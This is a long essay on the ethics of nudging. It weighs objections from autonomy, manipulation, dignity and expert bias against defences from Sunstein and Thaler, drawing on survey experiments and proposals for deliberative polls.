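Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the complaint about control in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They distinguish freedom, which depends on the options people have, from autonomy, which depends on how much control people have over how they weigh those options. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives employees a new option. If the employer studies their weaknesses and picks a default that gets them to save more, their options stay the same, but their savings now reflect the employer's tactics as well as their own judgement. Hausman and Welch think a government should be reluctant to influence its citizens except by rational persuasion, and they see organized attempts to shape choices as "disrespectful social control".

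They even suggest that shaping choices can be worse than open coercion. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has considered the fine and decided to comply. But if television stations could make people brush their teeth more often by flashing "Brush your teeth!" too briefly for anyone to notice, viewers would have better teeth without having decided to brush more. The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg makes a similar point in *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*. Motorcyclists know that the state wants to control them when it requires helmets, but diners probably won't notice how somebody has arranged the food.

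This complaint applies to a pension default that works on employees who never think about it. It doesn't apply to Luke's text message, which reminds him about the medicine and leaves the decision to him, or to a cooling-off period, which gives buyers a few days to cancel a purchase. Hausman and Welch accept cooling-off periods because they don't push people either way. Graphic pictures are a harder case, because a smoker can look at one and disagree with it, but the government uses a picture because it moves people more than a sentence with the same facts would.

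Hausman and Welch accept that things like wording and inertia often sway people when nobody has planned it, and that a choice may be just as much a person's own when somebody has. But they argue that calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another". If they are right, the complaint is about who decides, rather than about lost control. Joe, who takes whichever dish is at the front, has no more control over his choice when nobody planned the order than when the cafeteria's director did. But when she plans it, she decides what he eats. Whether that wrongs him seems to depend on what she is trying to do and how she does it.

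### Manipulation

Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, thinks a nudge manipulates people when whoever designs it wants to control their beliefs or actions and uses underhand means. If a government makes credit card companies state clearly how much customers pay in fees and interest, customers may spend less, but nobody has manipulated them. If it gives job-seekers bogus psychometric tests to make them more resilient, it has deceived them, however much good the tests do.

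Automatic enrolment can fall on either side of Wilkinson's line, depending on what its designers intend. Some designers expect people with good reasons not to save to opt out, and want them to, so they aren't trying to control anybody. Officials who plan to regulate if the nudge fails clearly want a particular result. Both might send out the same form, and an employee who received it couldn't tell the difference, which is a problem for any account that relies on intentions. Methods are no easier to classify, because the same information can influence people in different ways. When Wilkinson's water bill showed that his household used more than the average for its size, he looked for a leak and fixed it. Another customer might have cut back simply to be like the neighbours.

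In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens puts more weight on whether the result fits what the person wants overall. People who don't save because they find pensions baffling, never get round to the form or lack willpower are acting against their own aims, and a nudge can help them. People who have thought about it and see no need to save more are a different case. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's scheme Save More Tomorrow asks employees to commit next year's pay rise to their pension, which they accept much more readily than giving up money they already receive. Someone who doesn't want to save may still agree. Bovens compares this to signing a timeshare lease because the salesperson was clever. The person wants it in a way, but it doesn't fit with the rest of what they want.

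Philosophers have not settled which nudges are manipulative, as Robert Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. Noggle has argued that to manipulate people is to trick them into a mistake, such as giving a consideration more weight than it deserves. On that view, Luke's message is not manipulative, because his medicine deserves his attention. Whether the pictures on cigarette packets are manipulative depends on whether they make smoking seem more dangerous than it is, and so on how dangerous smokers thought it was beforehand. To know whether she was manipulating people, a planner would therefore need some of the facts that Rizzo and Whitman say planners lack.

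Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can respond to a nudge and still reason well, and that designers can take advantage of this too, leading people towards the designers' own ends. The hospital that profits by describing every operation by its survival rate is an example.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, says we can call an act manipulative when it makes too little use of people's ability to reflect and deliberate. He objects to manipulation because it is an affront to people's dignity and because their choices may end up serving the manipulator instead of themselves. His 2025 book *Manipulation* separates it from acceptable forms of influence, including nudges, although he wrote in 2026 that the worst nudges by private companies are manipulative. By the 2015 definition, however, a pension default looks manipulative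 whenever it works on employees who never read the letter about it, since it makes no use of their ability to reflect. The best defence of such a default is that the employer told them about it and is content for anyone to opt out.

Wilkinson adds that manipulation isn't always wrong. Painted lines that make drivers feel they are going faster than they are may prevent crashes, and he thinks that is worth a tiny bit of manipulation. He took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad to be enrolled automatically, so enrolling him would not have violated his autonomy. But this defence doesn't cover people who would not have agreed, or who never noticed the nudge.

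### Dignity

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to nudging on grounds of dignity in *It's All for Your Own Good*, a 2014 review of Sunstein's work. He wished somebody would make him a better chooser instead of exploiting "my current thoughtlessness and my shabby intuitions", even for his own benefit. He objected to the division between people who know better and the people they manage.

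Sunstein replies in *Misconceptions about Nudges* that a main point of nudging is to preserve people's freedom of choice, and therefore their capacity for agency. That doesn't answer Waldron's objection. A mother who lays out her grown son's clothes every morning leaves him free to wear something else, but he could still reasonably feel insulted.

Another reply compares defaults to handrails. Builders put handrails on staircases because anyone may stumble, and nobody takes offence. Similarly, a default that applies to everyone, including its designers, doesn't single anyone out. Sunstein and Thaler suspected they would have failed to return the parking form themselves.

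Leaving people to choose for themselves can be insulting too. In the Storrs lectures, Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who says that we patronize the poor by asking why they don't take more responsibility for their lives. Richer people need to take less, she says, because others have arranged so much for them that "if we do nothing, we are on the right track", while most of the poor are on the wrong track if they do nothing. Enrolling children automatically in free school lunches gives their parents a little of the help that richer families already have, and is less insulting than making them fill in a long application form.

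Waldron's complaint fits best when officials address adults who already know the facts. A smoker who has read all the warnings may take a picture of a diseased lung to mean that the government thinks she is stupid. Luke has no such reason to resent his doctor, who is helping him do what he wants. Wright and Ginsburg (2012) notice in *Behavioral Law and Economics* that *Nudge* begins with an easier case. Its opening example is a school cafeteria, where the diners are children, so it is weak evidence for how a government may treat adults.

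### Learning from mistakes

Wright, a law professor, and Ginsburg, a federal judge, think that libertarian paternalists ignore the value of being free to make mistakes. They borrow from the economist Amartya Sen the idea that freedom has a "process aspect", meaning that it matters whether people make their own choices as well as which options they have. Their practical argument is that people learn to decide well by deciding and seeing what happens, and some experiments suggest that adults improve when they get clear feedback. People also put more effort into a decision when more depends on it. Wright and Ginsburg conclude that making people's important decisions for them does the most damage, and that the ability to decide weakens without use.

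Bovens calls the possible result "infantilisation" and explains why it is hard to test. If countries with more paternalistic policies had less responsible citizens, the policies might have caused the irresponsibility, or the irresponsibility might have led to the policies. Wright and Ginsburg point to research showing that countries with a communist past have less entrepreneurship than others, even after adjusting for other differences. But communist governments restricted private business and, in Czechoslovakia for example, decided people's jobs and housing. Wright and Ginsburg acknowledge that nobody who wants to regulate on behavioural grounds proposes anything remotely as restrictive. We can therefore learn very little from this comparison about a pension plan that employees can leave.

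The argument is most plausible for decisions that people make often and whose results they see quickly. If a bank quietly moved money between accounts whenever a customer was about to overdraw, the customer might never learn to keep track of the balance. The argument is much weaker for pensions, because a worker who discovers at 65 that she should have saved more has learned it too late to act on it. Nothing Luke could learn from missing his pills would be worth the risk. Smokers who see pictures on cigarette packets still make the decision themselves.

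Wincewicz-Price (2019), in *Does behavioural economics equip policy-makers with a complete (enough) picture*, adds that people often discover what they want by choosing. For example, people marry without knowing all that marriage entails, and might not choose better if they did. An influence that gets people to act without thinking may cut this discovery short. This is a reason to ask employees every few years whether their savings default still suits them, since they may by then know more about the life they want, but it is not much of a reason to have no default.

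### Whether autonomy matters in itself

In the Storrs lectures, Sunstein distinguishes thin and thick versions of the objection from autonomy. In the thin version, people like making their own choices and feel frustrated when others interfere. Officials should take that into account, but the benefits of interfering may outweigh it, and many people would rather not choose in complicated or unfamiliar matters. In the thick version, freedom of choice is an end in itself, so a government needs an extremely strong reason to override it, and making people better off is not enough.

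Sunstein calls the thick version of the objection "a showstopper", because evidence about benefits can't answer it. But he doubts that it rules out nudges, and asks whether there is anything demeaning about automatic enrolment that people can leave. Nobody could make every decision for themselves, and Sunstein takes this to show that autonomy depends on others having arranged most things. He relies on the same idea when he defends a right to choose not to choose against those who would make every employee decide.

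Sunstein then suggests, in a thought he calls "perhaps reckless", that concern for autonomy may itself be a heuristic. Most people feel uncomfortable telling any lie, even one that would save a life, because "do not lie" is generally a good rule and they have absorbed it. Perhaps they value autonomy in the same way, because respecting people's choices usually makes them better off, and on reflection only welfare matters. Sunstein is right to be tentative, because the comparison shows that the rule against lying has exceptions but doesn't show that a lie is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off. Someone who has thought carefully about a helpful trick and still objects to it isn't relying on a rule of thumb.

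### Tests of an acceptable nudge

The bioethicist Yashar Saghai (2013) starts from the psychology that Thaler and Sunstein use, which divides the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. If nudges work through System 1, people respond to them without deliberating, so they may not be able to resist easily. Saghai therefore counts an influence as a nudge only if the person could easily do otherwise if she wanted to. In a reply to his critics that year, he explains that whether she could also depends on her circumstances and on the other influences acting on her.

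This test is better than counting how many people go along with a nudge. If 90 per cent of employees keep a default, most of them may like it, and the test concerns those who don't. But in *Shifting the concept of nudge*, a response to Saghai, Welch stresses that the influence must be easy to resist from that person's own perspective. Someone who doesn't mind forms can opt out of a pension in a minute, but doing so may be too much for someone who is ill, or who is in debt and has stopped opening letters. Sunstein allows in the Storrs lectures that, because inertia is powerful, talk of easy reversal might seem "a bit of rhetoric, even a fraud", though he still regards the freedom to opt out as a real safeguard.

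Nobody can resist a nudge they don't know about, so Bovens also requires that an alert person could detect each nudge. Announcing the technique isn't enough, because a government could announce that it uses subliminal images too. Bovens imagines officials who improve people's diets by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to see. Viewers who had heard of the policy still couldn't tell when it was acting on them, and the government could use the same method to advertise itself before an election. In a cafeteria, a watchful diner can see that the fruit comes first. Bovens doesn't insist on a sign explaining why, since he thinks such techniques "work best in the dark". His requirement gives some protection to the minority who never wanted the government to nudge them.

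Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Officials should adopt a policy only if they could and would defend it openly to citizens. Reminders and automatic enrolment easily meet this standard. Bogus tests for job-seekers do not, because officials could hardly explain them to the people who have to take them. Thaler and Sunstein also reject subliminal messages, even ones the government has announced, as "invisible and thus impossible to monitor".

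The principle is a useful check on officials, but Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that a nudge can satisfy it and still be unacceptable. The warning pictures on cigarette packets, for example, are plainly visible and governments defend them in public, yet a smoker can still complain that they rely on disgust instead of argument.

Other critics worry about the power nudging gives governments. The economist Edward Glaeser, whom Sunstein quotes, argues that voters can see how high a cigarette tax is but can't easily control messages that have to change with the situation. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* responds to a version of this worry, which is that if citizens can't control nudges, each new one adds to the government's uncontrolled power over them. Sunstein would make everything public and, where feasible, let people comment on proposed rules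 in advance. That suits cigarette warnings and fuel-economy labels, which attracted plenty of attention, but not the size of the plates in a canteen, which Lichtenberg doubts anyone would expect the managers to explain.

### What people do when they know

If nudges worked only when people were unaware of them, officials who disclosed them would lose much of the benefit. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with advance medical directives, documents in which people state the treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Participants completed a hypothetical directive with a default already selected. The researchers told some of them about the default beforehand and others afterwards, and gave people a chance to change their answers. The defaults still influenced what they chose.

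Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, found a different result among 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States. They asked the students to imagine a job that let them put up to 8 per cent of their salary into a savings account with an attractive interest rate, choosing the amount every month. One group could join an arrangement that would deduct 8 per cent automatically until they cancelled it. In the scenario for two other groups, the government had required employers to enrol everybody in this arrangement, but the students could opt out. These two groups differed only in whether they gave their opinion of the policy before or after deciding whether to opt out.

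| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined when the choice was theirs | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Stayed after the government enrolled them (opinion first) | 42% | 70% | 60% |
| Stayed after the government enrolled them (decision first) | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| Disliked the government's policy, among those who joined by choice | 59% | 26% | 42% |

Everyone had to answer, so the inertia that usually favours a default played no part, and a good many students apparently refused an arrangement they would otherwise have joined. Most were happy to stop deciding every month, as Sunstein would expect, but some of these students evidently wanted to choose that arrangement themselves. The choices were hypothetical, however, and students might not turn down a good savings plan with real money at stake.

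In another of Arad and Rubinstein's experiments, the government required workplace cafeterias to play background music that would unconsciously lead people to eat less unhealthy food. Between 31 and 45 per cent of students in each country disliked this, although at most 4 per cent disagreed with the aim. Hardly anyone minded green labels on healthy food, and 55 to 67 per cent preferred the labels even if the music would work better. People were more relaxed about restaurant menus that listed the healthiest dishes first. Among students who thought the government should do something about diet, 21 to 37 per cent would have preferred a phone app with nutritional information, even if it had a smaller effect.

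German and Israeli students who disliked the music mainly objected to the government influencing people without their knowledge. American students were more concerned that people would stop taking responsibility for their health, or that the government would go on to steer them on matters where citizens disagree about what is best. Wright and Ginsburg share this last concern and cite the history of seat belts. American regulators first required carmakers to install them, then briefly required a device that kept the car from starting until people buckled up, and later pressed the states to make wearing them compulsory.

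### Approval by a majority

Most surveys still find that people approve of nudges. Sunstein and the economist Lucia Reisch asked people in more than a dozen countries about 15 nudges, including calorie labels, graphic warnings on cigarettes and prominent displays of healthy food in supermarkets. Majorities in most countries approved of most of them, although support was markedly lower in Denmark, Hungary and Japan. Even in Arad and Rubinstein's experiments, only the German students were negative on balance, and only about automatic saving, which 53 per cent opposed. Surveys by William Hagman and colleagues in Sweden and the United States found that people generally accepted nudges, but a majority also considered them intrusive.

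Such survey answers are hard to interpret. David Tannenbaum and colleagues found that Americans' support for a nudge depends largely on which party proposes it and whether its goal is on their own side's agenda. Someone who approves of a healthy-eating nudge may be endorsing healthy eating or the current government, and may be thinking of other people's diets rather than their own.

Suppose, though, that a survey measured people's opinion of the method perfectly and 70 per cent approved. On the thin version of autonomy, this would matter a great deal, since it would suggest that steering frustrates relatively few people. It would also weaken Waldron's complaint somewhat, because it is harder to believe that steering insults people if most of them don't see it as an insult. On the thick version, each person has their own claim to choose, and the 70 per cent can't waive it for the other 30.

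Democracies overrule minorities all the time, as they do with taxes and helmet laws. But a motorcyclist who opposes a helmet law knows that she has lost and can campaign to repeal it, while an employee who objects to defaults can't contest one he doesn't know about. How well a nudge respects such people therefore depends less on the size of the majority than on whether they can notice it and easily refuse it. Luke can tell his doctor to stop texting. An employer can use an employee's first payslip to explain the default and how to opt out. A smoker can't opt out of the picture on the packet, so she can only try to change the policy through politics.

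Officials can sometimes respect objectors with almost no loss of participation by asking everyone to choose. Lichtenberg describes an online experiment in which Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people about organ donation. When people were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent remained donors. When they had to opt in, 42 per cent did, and when they had to choose one way or the other, 79 per cent chose to donate. Presuming consent gained only three percentage points over asking for it, a small benefit compared with the religious objections of someone who might never have noticed the default. An employer loses more participants by asking about pensions, because requiring a choice produces fewer savers than automatic enrolment.

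## The objection that experts are no better placed to decide

Someone has to choose the default savings rate that most workers will keep and the warning picture that every smoker will see on a cigarette pack. Sunstein and Thaler leave such decisions to officials and employers, advised by people who study human error. Critics reply that these people make the same errors as everybody else, and that some of them have their own reasons for steering others.

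### Planners who share the biases

Gigerenzer sees an unresolved contradiction in libertarian paternalism. Its supporters say that experts have ordinary human biases, yet they expect experts to work out rationally what other people need. He adds that Thaler and Sunstein joke about their own lapses but write as if they could overcome them.

Experts can share other people's biases and still help them choose better, because many biases depend on the situation. A cafeteria director who can't resist cake can still see that her customers would be healthier eating fruit, and she plans the display at her desk, when she isn't hungry.

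In *Expert Paternalism* (2012), Blumenthal replies that experts need only make better policy decisions than citizens do on their own, although critics insist that they be free of bias. Experts have statistics that individuals lack, and they don't feel the fear or desire of the person choosing. They also tend to decide in groups, and group discussion can reduce the influence of emotion.

Research on expert judgement is mixed. The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies in which experts judged unreliably and were subject to the same illusions as laypeople. Other studies found skill among weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges and accountants. Trial judges fall somewhere in between. They showed some common biases in experiments, but framing swayed them less than it swayed laypeople, and they were less prone to hindsight bias when deciding whether there had been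 good grounds for a search warrant.

Blumenthal concludes that experts are less vulnerable to bias in their own field. Exceptions include the gynaecologists who misjudged what a positive mammogram means. The field also matters. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but an employer who sets a savings default may never learn whether it suited the people who kept it. Blumenthal concedes that experts struggle to predict human behaviour, which is a large part of a choice architect's job.

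He also cites a review of about a hundred studies that compared experts' judgements of individual cases with the predictions of statistical formulas. The formula did as well or better in virtually every study. Blumenthal takes this as support for policies based on averages, but it is at least as good a reason to trust published data over anyone's professional judgement, including that of nudge designers.

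Expertise also settles some questions better than others. Toxicologists know better than shoppers which food additives are poisonous, and shoppers want to avoid those additives. Blumenthal also treats a healthy future as objectively better than a fleeting pleasure, which makes an expert on health something like an expert on how to live. But a smoker who understands the risks and carries on has not made a mistake that a toxicologist could point to. Some critics say that planners can't know each person's tastes. Blumenthal replies that legislators don't know each driver's tastes either, and still set speed limits. But speeding endangers other people, so even Mill could accept those limits.

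Finally, an expert's mistakes affect more people. Health campaigners used to urge women to examine their own breasts every month, and some researchers suggested persuading more women to do so by stressing what they could lose otherwise. According to Gigerenzer, randomised trials found no evidence that self-examination reduces deaths from breast cancer, but found that it leads to more biopsies. The campaigners need not have been careless or greedy to make this mistake. When people decide for themselves, some do too much and others too little, whereas a successful nudge based on a mistake leads most of them into the same error. Experts who are right slightly more often than laypeople may therefore do more harm when they are wrong.

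### Doctors who steer their patients

An expert who knows what is best for someone may still recommend something else. Gigerenzer says a benevolent choice architect has to understand the scientific evidence, have no conflicts of interest, and not make decisions to protect themselves. He argues that health care in the United States, Germany and other Western countries typically fails on all three counts.

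In a survey of 824 doctors in Pennsylvania, 93 per cent admitted to practising defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary scans, antibiotics or surgery to protect themselves from lawsuits. But these doctors worked in specialties that attract many lawsuits, such as surgery and obstetrics, and those who admitted to the practice may do it rarely.

Another study found that 70 to 80 per cent of American primary care physicians did not understand survival rates in cancer screening. Screening can raise these rates without anyone living longer. Suppose a man's symptoms reveal a cancer when he is 67, and he dies at 70. He does not count as a five-year survivor, but he would if screening had found the cancer when he was 60 and he had still died at 70. Gigerenzer points out that it is easy to manipulate doctors who miss this into recommending tests that do more harm than good.

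Experts' financial interests can also conflict with the interests of the people they steer. An estimated one million American children have unnecessary CT scans each year, which are lucrative for providers and expose each child to about as much radiation as a hundred chest X-rays. Sunstein once suggested that hospitals might frame options so that patients choose the procedures that are clearly best, even if a small risk of failure frightens some of them. Gigerenzer agrees that this would be useful if hospitals had no conflicting interests. But many hospitals recommended routine blood tests for prostate cancer even though the National Cancer Institute had warned that this screening can do more harm than good.

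These figures show that someone can know much more than the people they advise and still be a poor choice to steer them. They don't show that patients would do better without doctors, and few doctors design nudges. The figures also make it harder to rely on courts to hold experts to account, since in Gigerenzer's view lawsuits lead many doctors to recommend something other than the best treatment.

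### What people do when they can limit others' choices

Even honest and well-informed planners may steer people towards the planners' own ideals. Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels (2021) tested this in *What Motivates Paternalism?* In their experiments, some participants acted as choice architects and decided which options other participants would have. The options were payments at different dates, such as 100 now or 120 next month. The choice architects often removed the smaller, earlier payments, although they could have given advice instead, and they believed that removing them helped the choosers.

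The choice architects did this even when all the payments lay in the future. Present bias can't justify that, because it distorts a choice only when one of the payments is immediate. They acted as if they wanted other people to live up to the architects' own aspirations, rather than mainly removing the options they wished they could resist themselves. Their decisions in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

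These participants were not officials, who might know more about the people they steer and have to give reasons. But *Exploring the (behavioural) political economy of nudging* (Schubert, 2017) describes a survey by Pedersen and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. People who thought they had more self-control than average were more likely to support paternalistic policies, so much of the demand for such policies seems to come from people who don't think they need them. An earlier study had found that smokers trying to quit supported restrictions on smoking, as Sunstein's Ted might, but Pedersen and colleagues could not confirm this.

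If planners tend to promote their own ideals, it matters who they are. Liscow and Markovits (2022), in *Democratizing Behavioral Economics*, point out that economists, who do much of this work, are an unusual group. Women make up 20 per cent of economics professors at selective American public universities but 51 per cent of the population, and Black and Hispanic people make up 8 per cent of those professors but 28.5 per cent of the population. Full professors in departments that grant doctorates earn more than $215,000 a year on average. In laboratory experiments, economists have kept more of a windfall for themselves than other people did and contributed less to shared projects, although researchers disagree about whether economics makes people selfish or attracts selfish people.

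The experiments on selfishness matter least here, since a stingy economist can still give good advice about pensions. The salaries matter more, because saving more for old age may seem obviously sensible to someone on $215,000 a year, while a low-paid worker who does so may fall behind on the rent. Liscow and Markovits argue that economists used to have a good answer to such worries. As long as they assumed that people were rational, they could judge what was good for people by what people chose, so their own tastes did not come into it. Once behavioural economists say that choices are full of mistakes, they need another measure, and their own values may influence it.

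### Pressure from interest groups

Blumenthal thinks critics exaggerate the danger of what political scientists call capture, in which regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. Cary Coglianese found that industry participated more than environmental groups in the early stages of rule-making at the Environmental Protection Agency, but did not seem to have more influence as a result. In a review of thirty studies, Paul Burstein found that interest groups influenced policy less than he had expected. Regulated companies also tend to favour strong court review of agencies' decisions, which would be odd if they expected to control the agencies.

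Blumenthal calls this research somewhat mixed. Much of it concerns American agencies that write binding rules while politicians, courts and rival interest groups watch, so it is less reassuring about a default or wording that no rival group notices. Schubert reports a suggestion by the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes that the right to opt out may make matters worse. Officials who believe that anyone can easily leave a default may take less care in setting it, which makes it easier for companies to influence which default they choose. A pension provider, for instance, could gain a great deal from a default fund with slightly higher fees.

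Gigerenzer's main example of conflicting interests comes from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when governments bought vaccines and antiviral drugs on the advice of the World Health Organization. Many of the organisation's expert advisers had financial ties to companies that made the drugs. The example is weaker than it looks, because Gigerenzer's doubts are about the drug Tamiflu, whereas Sunstein had suggested giving people maps to the nearest vaccination centre.

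In *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, an essay for the libertarian site Cato Unbound, Whitman expects companies to use better motives as cover for their own interests. His examples are milk producers who want restrictions on soft drinks and financial firms who want people to save more. He borrows a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that both Baptists and bootleggers had reason to support Prohibition, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers for profit. Whitman thinks behavioural economists are in danger of acting like the Baptists, by making the moral case for policies that benefit these companies.

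Officials can also be biased even when no company is pressing them. Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi, whom Schubert cites, report that the Environmental Protection Agency apparently uses findings from behavioural economics only when those findings favour more regulation. Voters may not correct such biases. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so people have less reason to examine their political beliefs than to compare two cars they might buy.

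### Steering that nobody answers

In *Nudge and Democracy* (2011), the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes a *New Scientist* article he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Their main complaint about nudging is that ordinary people have no means of commenting on planners' prescriptions, let alone correcting them, so planners have "no systematic way of detecting their own errors". Farrell and Shalizi think that democratic government is slow and messy but better at finding out what people's interests are.

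A reader of Farrell's post objected that a law requiring employers to enrol their workers comes from elected legislators, and that voters who dislike it can say so at the polls. That is a good answer for laws, but Schubert observes that governments typically introduce nudges by executive order, which spares them the bargaining needed to pass a law, and that people are less likely to notice and resist them. People can fight policies they know about, whether or not those policies are good. Denmark introduced a tax on fatty food in 2011, but it was so unpopular that the government had to withdraw it in 2013. New York's limit on the size of sugary drinks ended in 2014 after a court ruled against it.

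A default produces less information of this kind, because a low opt-out rate may only mean that few workers have thought about it. Schubert infers that politicians prefer nudges partly because nudges lose them less support. He assumes that politicians calculate how to get re-elected, but he offers little direct evidence that they choose nudges for this reason.

### Slippery slopes

Wright and Ginsburg use the history of seat belts to warn that mild paternalism leads to harsher kinds. Whitman explains how this could happen, using the same research that advocates of nudging use. People tend to avoid options that look extreme. For example, buyers divide about equally between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, but more choose the mid-priced one when the shop also displays an expensive one. Similarly, automatic enrolment in a pension now looks like a compromise between leaving people alone and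 forcing them to save. Once every employer uses it, it will look like the hands-off option, and automatic increases will look moderate. After a few more steps, a compulsory plan with a fixed minimum may look moderate too.

People also pay little attention to small changes, and many paternalistic policies come in degrees. A government can raise a tax on sweets a penny at a time, or add one more form that people must fill in to opt out. Politicians, who are as short-sighted as anyone else, may not think about where this leads. Whitman says the risk of a slippery slope should count against the first step, but he doesn't treat it as a decisive objection, and he says some policies may still be worth adopting.

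Thaler replied jokingly that Whitman had "bathmophobia", a fear of stairs and slopes, but he also argued that Whitman had given no evidence that the risk was real. Companies had used automatic enrolment and Save More Tomorrow for more than a decade without any slide into compulsion. Smoking bans became stricter, but mainly to protect other people from smoke. Prohibition ended in repeal. Opponents of almost any reform have predicted disaster, including those who said that an all-volunteer army would become a band of mercenaries. Thaler also asked why small steps should lead only towards more paternalism, when they could equally lead towards less.

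Prohibition is a poor example for Thaler's side. The legal scholar Jonathan Klick pointed out in the same exchange that the temperance movement began by asking people to sign a voluntary pledge, then pressed for local and state bans, and finally obtained a national one. That is close to the slide that Whitman describes, even though Americans repealed the national ban after 14 years. The psychologist Shane Frederick gave a reason to expect less escalation. If a park puts up a sign warning swimmers about a dangerous river and fewer people drown, the public will probably see less need for a stronger sign.

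Thaler is right to ask for evidence, and nobody in the exchange offered more than a handful of cases. But his best evidence comes from companies, which can't make saving compulsory for the whole country. The slippery-slope argument is weak against reminders and labels, which have no obvious next step. It is stronger where a policy comes in degrees and somebody profits from each increase. Sunstein and Thaler's 2003 article gave some grounds for worry, since it said a paternalist who was confident about other people's welfare would be willing to impose real costs on those who opted out. When Whitman quoted this, Thaler called the passage "admittedly tortuous" and said he and Sunstein had left it out of *Nudge*.

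Schubert thinks the slope could also run the other way, with governments using nudges as a reason to abandon stricter regulation.

### Who appoints the choice architect

All these objections depend on who does the steering. Research that Blumenthal cites suggests that Americans would gladly leave nearly all political decisions to officials if they believed the officials were not self-serving. They want to avoid "government by people who act selfishly", and some choice architects offer much better protection against that than others.

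An American regulator has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, and a court can throw the rule out if the reasons for it are inadequate. In 1983 the Supreme Court used this power in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a case about defaults that predates the term "nudge". The regulator had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because drivers could detach the automatic belts and it doubted that many people would use them. The Court found this reasoning inadequate because a driver has to do something to detach an automatic belt, so inertia would favour wearing it. The regulator had to reconsider its decision in public.

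Government behavioural units work under fewer constraints. Ministers or a president set them up, and voters can remove those politicians, but rewording a letter or a form does not usually require public comment. According to Schubert, in 2013 the Behavioural Insights Team gave unemployed people in Loughton, England, one of the bogus tests that Wilkinson condemns. They didn't know they were part of an experiment. A duty to publish the plan and invite comments first would probably have stopped the trial.

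Employers are a more mixed case. Thaler's example is his own university, where staff choose their benefits for the next year every November. If someone forgets, the university keeps them on the same health plan. Some employers cancel the benefit instead, which saves them the most money. An employer could also move forgetful staff to whichever plan costs it least. Thaler says the employer should choose whatever it thinks would make the staff best off. But the employer pays part of the bill, and nobody reviews its decision. Staff can leave, but few would change jobs over a bad default.

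Whitman trusts private choice architects more than public ones, because people can shop elsewhere or look for another employer, whereas most have only one government. Competition protects people from nudges they notice and dislike, but it does little about those they miss, such as subscriptions that renew automatically, and companies may profit from these. A reader of Farrell's post mentioned American college officials who took payments from lenders in return for listing them as "preferred". Students could borrow from anyone they liked in a competitive market, but many would have assumed that the college had picked the lenders for the students' benefit.

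So a company may be the easiest to leave and also have the most to gain from steering people badly, while a regulator whose rules nobody can escape may have to explain its decisions the most.

### Letting a sample of citizens decide

Liscow and Markovits accept that people's everyday choices contain mistakes and so are an unreliable guide to what is good for them. They would teach a representative sample of people about their likely biases and then ask them to decide, rather than have experts work out what people would choose without the mistakes. They borrow the method from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin has championed. Participants read briefing papers, question experts who disagree with one another, discuss the issue in small groups and vote by secret ballot.

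Liscow and Markovits imagine that Michigan is considering whether to enrol workers automatically in a state retirement account, with the right to opt out. About 500 residents would meet for a day, including retired people who know what it is like to live on savings. One expert would explain how present bias could lead people to save too little, and another would dispute that it does. Others would argue for and against the scheme, taking account of poorer families who need the money now. Participants could use a program that shows how different savings rates would affect what they could spend over their lives. They would then say how much they intend to save, whether the state should adopt the scheme, and whether it should exempt people on low incomes.

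Liscow and Markovits estimate that this would cost $250,000. If a million people were affected for ten years, the poll would pay for itself as long as it made each of them better off by 2.5 cents a year.

A planner could learn something from the answers that savings records cannot show. If the lowest-paid participants hardly changed their minds after learning about present bias, and most of them opposed the scheme, Liscow and Markovits would take this as a sign that these participants save little because they are short of money rather than short-sighted. The method also addresses the complaint about economists' unusual backgrounds, since economists would explain the biases without deciding what follows from them. It also gives planners some of the feedback that Farrell and Shalizi say they lack.

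Deliberative polls have a decent record on other subjects. When Texas used one to plan its electricity supply, the share of participants willing to pay higher bills for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent after hearing both sides. Fishkin's research also found that participants did not generally move towards the views of the richer and better educated members. But those polls asked people about shared policies. A citizens' jury on obesity in the Australian state of Victoria came closer to personal behaviour, but its organisers began by telling the jurors that "We have a problem with obesity", which is part of what the jurors should have been deciding. Liscow and Markovits present their version as a research agenda and don't claim that anyone has tried it.

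Someone would still have to choose the experts and write the briefing papers. Liscow and Markovits admit that no description of the evidence is entirely neutral and that an official acting in bad faith could pick speakers to get the desired result. Even an honest lesson may push people in one direction. After a morning of learning that people give too much weight to the present, participants may well decide that they should save more. Sunstein's survey question about self-control had a similar weakness. Inviting an expert to argue the other side would reduce the lesson's influence, but nobody has measured by how much.

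The poll would also lead only five hundred residents to think carefully about their savings, and wouldn't change how millions of others choose. A worker who disagrees with the sample's verdict would be in much the same position as one who disagrees with an expert's, and would need the same right to opt out. Liscow and Markovits restrict the method to policies that aim at people's own well-being. They leave out questions about rights and conflicts between groups, and decisions such as which medicines are safe, where people agree on the goal and need experts to tell them how to reach it.

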